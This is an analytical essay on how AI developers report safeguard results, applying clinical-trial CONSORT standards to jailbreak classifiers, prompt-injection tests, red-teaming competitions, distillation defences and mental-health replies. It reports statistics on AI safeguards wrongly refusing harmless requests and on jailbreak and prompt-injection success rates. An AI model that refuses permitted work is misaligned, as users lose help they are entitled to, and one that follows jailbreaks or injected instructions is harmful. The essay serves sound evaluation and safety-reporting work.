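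The hard tests may be poor proxies for real use, but the live measurements may also be too imprecise to detect a change. OpenAI said that undesired replies in the GPT-5.1 trial were extremely rare and the samples relatively small. If each group is expected to have only a few failures, even a doubling can easily go unnoticed. Neither result shows that GPT-5.6 Sol is safe or that it is worse than its predecessor.

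In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced the simulated conversations without giving any results. Three months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that "safe-response performance improved by 50%" in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A rise in safe replies from 60% to 90% would fit that description and cut failures by 75%, but a rise from 20% to 30% would also fit and cut failures by only 12.5%. OpenAI may instead have meant a rise of 50 percentage points.

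### From a compliant reply to a better outcome

Even with the baseline, the calculation would give only the number of people who receive a failing reply. A compliant reply can prevent harm only if it changes what a person does. Someone may read a hotline number and not call it, or call and get no useful help. Other people would have sought help whatever the chatbot wrote. To address emotional reliance, OpenAI trains the model to encourage contact with other people, but its figures don't show whether users then spend more time with friends.

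Experts also disagree about what a good reply is. Platformer, a technology newsletter, notes that the clinicians disagreed up to 29% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, and that there is little agreement on what developers should do when a user expresses thoughts of self-harm. Better compliance with a guide won't help users if the replies it recommends are ineffective.

Like most safety benchmarks, the count of failing replies also doesn't measure severity. The failures removed in a 65% fall could be mostly mild, such as not suggesting that the user talk to a friend, and include few replies that encourage a delusion.

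An article on the MIT Media Lab's website reports that researchers at an MIT lab found the new model significantly improved in conversations that imitated mental health crises. This makes it less likely that the improvement is only a product of OpenAI's own tests, but the users were simulated, so the research could not measure outcomes for real people.

### Attacks stopped and harmless requests refused

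A safeguard's drawbacks, like its benefits, should be converted into numbers of people affected. Anthropic has published figures on both for Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates the filters' training examples from a written list of rules, or constitution.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, a relative reduction of 95%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The 2026 version refuses 0.05% of requests and adds about 1% to computing costs.

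Anthropic describes the change in refusals as an 87% drop, but the two rates were measured differently. The 0.38-point increase in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) came from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The 0.05% in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a share of all queries during a month when the new system ran on real traffic in a trial mode. A conversation can contain many queries, so a rate per conversation will usually be higher. That paper's own version of the older system refused 0.073% of production queries, which makes the drop about 32%.

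To compare the number of attacks stopped with the number of harmless messages refused, we need the share of real messages that are jailbreak attempts of this kind. Anthropic's figures don't include it, so we assume three values in the table. We also assume that the test results hold in real use, that the successor stops the same share of attacks as the first version, and that the 0.38 percentage points apply to messages. Under these assumptions, the first version refuses 380 harmless messages per 100,000 and the successor refuses 50.

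| Assumed attack prevalence | Attacks stopped per 100,000 messages | Harmless refusals per attack stopped, first version | Harmless refusals per attack stopped, successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.2 | 47 | 6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.82 | 466 | 61 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.082 | 4,657 | 613 |

The relative reduction is 95% in every row, but the number of harmless refusals per attack stopped varies a hundredfold. The table slightly overstates the successor's harmless refusals, because its 50 refusals include any attacks it blocked. That total also means attacks can't be much more common than in the first row. If 1 in 1,000 messages were an attack, the successor would have to stop 82 attacks per 100,000 messages, but it refuses only 50 messages in total.

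Assuming that the successor stops the same share of attacks is cautious if Anthropic is right that the successor is more robust, but the evidence for greater robustness is weak. Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older system and one in 198,000 against the successor. The rate fell by 73%, but with so few found, the 95% interval for the change runs from a 96% fall to a doubling. These rates can't replace the 4.4% in the calculation, because an attacker can reuse a single vulnerability many times.

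The same units apply to OpenAI's mental health update. Of every 100,000 messages, 50 contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Assuming 10% of replies to those messages failed before the update, it cuts failing replies from 5 to 1.75 per 100,000 messages, preventing 3.25. If it also caused unnecessary crisis advice in 0.1% of replies to the other messages, that would add 100 unwanted replies per 100,000 messages, or about 31 for each failing reply prevented. OpenAI hasn't published a rate of unnecessary crisis advice for the October update. For the May 2026 changes, OpenAI reports that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the added safety context, which is reassuring but can't be converted into a number of unwanted replies.

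### When a tiny absolute effect is enough

In the last row of the classifier table, the safeguard screens about 1.2 million messages for each attack it stops. Whether it is still worthwhile depends on how much worse a successful attack is than a wrongly refused request. The break-even ratio is the number of harmless requests refused per attack stopped. In that row, a successful attack would have to be at least 4,657 times as bad as a wrong refusal to justify the first version, but only 613 times as bad to justify the successor.

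Most successful jailbreaks probably cause no harm. Suppose that one in 10 million leads to an attack that kills 10,000 people, and that each wrong refusal wastes five minutes. These numbers are invented. Stopping 1,000 jailbreaks then prevents one death on average. To stop that many, the successor wrongly refuses 613,000 requests, which wastes almost 6 years of people's time. The first version wastes about 44 years. If a typical death takes away 40 years of life, the first version saves roughly as much time as it wastes, and the successor saves about seven times as much as it wastes.

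The same reasoning would not support an equally intrusive filter against mild insults, even if it also stopped 95% of them. The reasoning also depends heavily on the chance that a successful jailbreak leads to a real attack, which nobody has measured. If the chance were one in a billion, neither version would be worth using on these assumptions. The laboratory trial with novices, in which access to AI models didn't detectably increase completed work, suggests this chance may have been very low for untrained people with mid-2025 models. It could be higher for skilled attackers or with newer models. A developer that defends a filter by citing how severe an attack would be should state the chance it assumed.

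## Write up a mitigation result so that others can judge it

A developer who tests a safeguard knows how many attempts the test included, how the grader worked and how much the safeguard hindered ordinary users, but readers know only what the developer reports. Readers of clinical trials have the same problem, so in 1996 medical researchers published a reporting checklist called CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). Many trial reports still don't follow it, but much of it applies to tests of AI safeguards.

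### What CONSORT requires

The 2010 edition of CONSORT only recommended giving both absolute and relative effects for binary outcomes, such as death or survival. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) dropped the word "recommended" and made both effects part of item 26, which covers every primary and secondary outcome. The item also includes the number of participants analysed, the result in each group, and the precision of the estimate, such as a 95% confidence interval.

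*CONSORT 2025 expanded checklist of detailed information* (Hopewell, Chan and Collins, 2025) adds that authors should give the number of participants who had the event as well as the total. They should also report harms in absolute and relative terms where appropriate.

*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the 2010 edition, reprints a good example from a trial comparing two kinds of drug that reduce stomach acid. In one group, 2,459 of 13,415 patients (18.3%) died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 2,333 of 13,356 (17.5%) in the other. The risk ratio was 1.05 (95% interval 1.00 to 1.10) and the absolute difference was 0.93 percentage points (−0.01 to 1.88). The raw counts give a difference of 0.86 points, so the published 0.93 probably includes a statistical adjustment, which readers could not notice without the counts.

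Trials that measure a proxy have an additional checklist, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024), which modified nine of the 2010 items and added two. Authors should state in the abstract that the main outcome is a surrogate and name the outcome it replaces. They should also give the evidence that the surrogate is valid, or state that there is none, and say whether the evidence covers the same kind of treatment, disease and patient.

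Manyara and colleagues contrast two examples. Trials of a drug that lowers parathyroid hormone used the hormone as a surrogate because studies had found that patients with high levels died more often, which is only a correlation. Blood pressure has much better support, from a meta-analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants. But if a trial lowered blood pressure with a procedure on the nerves of the kidneys, Manyara and colleagues would still want its report to say that this evidence comes from drugs.

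Under the checklist, researchers also report whether the trial was large and long enough to detect harms, and how they plan to confirm the effect on the real outcome. They don't have to change the trial's design. A researcher with an unvalidated surrogate can comply by saying so, and an AI developer with an unvalidated benchmark could do the same.

### How often authors comply

Rombach, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, examined 200 trials published in January 2019 whose main outcome was binary. Of the 198 that reported an analysis, only 16 (8%) gave both the relative and absolute effects with confidence intervals. In the abstracts, which are all that many readers read, 3% did. Another 75 trials (38%) gave no effect size, only a p-value, which measures how surprising the result would be if the treatment did nothing.

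Other reviews found similar results. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* reports that 8% to 20% of trials follow the advice on both effects, and that absolute effects are missing more often than relative ones. Reporting on surrogates is also often poor. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of trials from 2005 and 2006 in which only 37 of the 109 that relied on a surrogate discussed whether it was valid. They also couldn't find a good example of a trial report that explained how participants were told about the use of a surrogate, so they adapted a quotation from a trial protocol.

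CONSORT may still have improved reporting despite these figures. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review covering 16,604 trials, in which reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 items, though they acknowledge that better journals may have been more likely to endorse it. The low compliance also dates from when the checklist only recommended giving both effects, and the firmer 2025 wording may help.

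Rombach and colleagues suggest that the rule may be too demanding, because most statistical methods produce either an absolute or a relative effect, not both. They argue that the event rate in each group plus one measure of effect could fully describe the result. They don't think a paper can leave out the uncertainty just because readers can calculate it.

### What readers can calculate from AI announcements

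On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced a large reduction in distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's output. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. Reasoning tokens are pieces of text a model produces while working towards an answer. Anthropic also reported a false positive rate of less than 0.1%.

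A reduction of 90% to 99% means attackers still get between 1% and 10% of what they got before. The amount they still extract could therefore vary tenfold, which is easy to miss when only the reduction is reported. Readers can't calculate how many tokens that is, because the published figures include no count from before or after the mitigation.

In February, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Taking 90% to 99% off the 16 million would not show how many exchanges remain, because an exchange can contain any number of reasoning tokens and the February count covered three named companies over an earlier period.

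The result also depends on how Anthropic identifies the attackers. If it detected 90% of extraction before the new safeguards but only 50% afterwards, because the remaining attackers hid better, a measured fall of 90% would be a true fall of 82%. The number of tokens is itself a proxy for how much a rival's model improves. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that rivals want either good answers to train on directly or large numbers of tasks for reinforcement learning. Perhaps they could collect some of this material without seeing Claude's reasoning.

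The news report gives no unit for the false positive rate. If it's a share of harmless requests, the safeguards wrongly block up to 100 in every 100,000. If it's a share of accounts, the effect on users could be quite different. Either way, the announcement gives the benefit in relative terms and the false positives in absolute terms, which Alonso-Coello and colleagues call mismatched framing. Readers can't work out how many harmless users the safeguards affect for each attacker they stop.

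Researchers can publish counts even for a very large test. Gray Swan (2025) reported that participants in a month-long competition made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, which is 3.4%, or about one in every 29 attempts. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou) describes results from Gray Swan's competitions both as a 100% attack success rate and as one violation in every 25 chats. Both can be true if the first counts agents that somebody eventually broke and the second counts conversations. Gray Swan's total can't show which of the 22 models were robust, and it can't show the effect of a safeguard because there was no matching run with one added.

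Buyers also struggle to compare developers, because the developers don't test the same things. VentureBeat compared what four of them had published on prompt injection by spring 2026. Anthropic reported results for four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing). OpenAI reported results only for connectors, which link a model to outside services. Meta used a public benchmark with 97 tasks, and Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

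### A template

A report on an AI safeguard should contain the following.

| Line | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rates | The failure rate with and without the safeguard, each with its count and total | Readers can calculate the other measures of effect from these |
| Reductions | The absolute and relative reductions, each with a 95% interval that allows for similar attempts | A percentage alone hides the size of the problem, and a few failures either way can change it |
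| Attempts | How many tries the attacker had per goal, and whether the rates count tries or goals | More tries raise the rates and can shrink the relative reduction |
| Grader | True and false positive rates, measured separately with and without the safeguard | The safeguard may change the grader's mistakes as well as the model's behaviour |
| Prompts | Who wrote or selected the prompts, and which models they used in doing so | Prompts chosen because an old model failed on them make a new one look better |
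| Link to harm | Evidence that safeguards which improve this score also reduce harm, or a statement that there is none | A score can improve without any benefit to people |
| Real use | Estimated failures per 100,000 real requests, with the assumed prevalence | Test prompts don't occur in the same proportions as real requests |
| Severity | Failures at each level of severity, with and without the safeguard | The safeguard may remove mostly mild failures |
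| Costs | Harmless requests refused per 100,000, plus any delay or expense | Readers can weigh these against the benefit only if the units match |

The report should also say whether the grader could tell which answers came from the safeguarded system. In medicine, withholding this information is called blinding. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that trials without blinding have usually reported larger treatment effects, although some studies found no difference, and that blinding matters most when the outcome is a matter of judgement. Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is often a matter of judgement. It's better to describe what the grader saw than just to call the grading "blinded". In one survey of 200 trials described as double blind, about one in five had failed to blind the participants, the carers or the people collecting the data. An AI grader may also recognise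 the safeguard from the style of the answers.

The severity line resembles a rule in the surrogate checklist. When a trial's main outcome combines a surrogate with other events, Manyara and colleagues ask researchers to report the effect on each one. Otherwise a fall in the least important event could account for the whole result. Benchmarks that count all failures equally have the same weakness.

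Readers also need to know what residual rate the developer would accept. A developer that hasn't stated a limit before the test can call almost any residual rate acceptable afterwards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining the maximum risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scoring involved judgement and covered what companies wrote, not what they do.

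Nine lines are too many for a news release. A shorter version could follow Rombach and colleagues' suggestion and give both rates with their counts, one reduction with its interval, and a link to the full template.

### The template filled in

Anthropic's November 2025 browser test of Claude Opus 4.5 is a good case to try because Anthropic published more about it than developers often do. A dash marks anything Anthropic did not report alongside the rates.

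| Line | Opus 4.5 with the improved browser safeguards |
|---|---|
| Rates | 8.0% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 1.4% with them, from about 2,500 attempts each |
| Reductions | 6.6 percentage points, or 83%. Intervals: – |
| Attempts | 100 per test environment. The rates count attempts |
| Grader | – |
| Prompts | An automated attacker produced the attacks, and only those the model encountered counted. Choice of environments: – |
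| Link to harm | – |
| Real use | – |
| Severity | – |
| Costs | – |

Readers can roughly estimate the missing intervals. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from 75% to 88% for the relative reduction and from 5.4 to 7.8 points for the absolute one. If attempts in the same environment had a modest correlation of 0.1, the intervals would widen to about 43% to 95% and 2.8 to 10.4 points. The safeguards almost certainly stopped many of this attacker's attempts, but the true relative reduction could be far from 83%. Anthropic could settle which interval is closer to the truth by publishing the number of successes in each environment, which wouldn't reveal any of the attacks.

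Outsiders can't work out the other missing figures, such as the failure rate in real use or how often the safeguards interrupt harmless tasks. So the table is good evidence that the safeguards work against one attacker, but it wouldn't be enough for a company deciding whether to switch them on.

### Objections to publishing this much

Companies may consider failure rates in real traffic confidential, and attackers might learn something from them. These concerns don't justify omitting most of the template, because only the real-use line, and sometimes the costs, require customer data. OpenAI has published rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, so confidentiality isn't always an obstacle. Attackers would learn little from an overall rate that they couldn't discover by trying. A breakdown by type of attack is reasonable to withhold from the public, since it would help them decide where to concentrate,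 but the developer could show it to an outside auditor. Hopewell and colleagues sensibly ask researchers who don't plan to share their trial data to say so and explain why. If AI developers did the same, readers could distinguish a figure that the developer withheld from one that nobody measured.

A more basic objection is that attacks have no stable base rate. Gray Swan's 3.4% came from one month in which it awarded $171,800 in prizes. A different prize, group of participants or month would have produced a different rate. A single new technique can also spread quickly. Zou says 15% to 50% of attacks that work on one model also work on others.

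This objection is a good reason to date every rate, name the attacker and avoid a single estimate for real use. The developer can instead give a range of results for different assumed prevalences. It isn't a reason to publish only the relative reduction, which is calculated from the same two unstable rates. If a new attack gets past the safeguard, the 83% will be as out of date as the 1.4%. The objection applies to any precise forecast of successful attacks, but not to reporting what happened in the test.

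Small absolute figures might also make people complacent. They made people less willing to take statins, and a manager who reads that a safeguard prevents one failure in 100,000 replies may decide not to bother. Adding the number of replies helps, because at a billion replies a day the safeguard prevents 10,000 failures a day.

Scale doesn't help when nobody expects a failure this year but a single one would be a catastrophe. The objection is partly right here, because the rate is small and the severity is a guess. The developer should describe the worst plausible outcome and state the probability it assumed. Reporting a percentage reduction instead of the rate wouldn't solve the problem, because "99% fewer" can also make people complacent.
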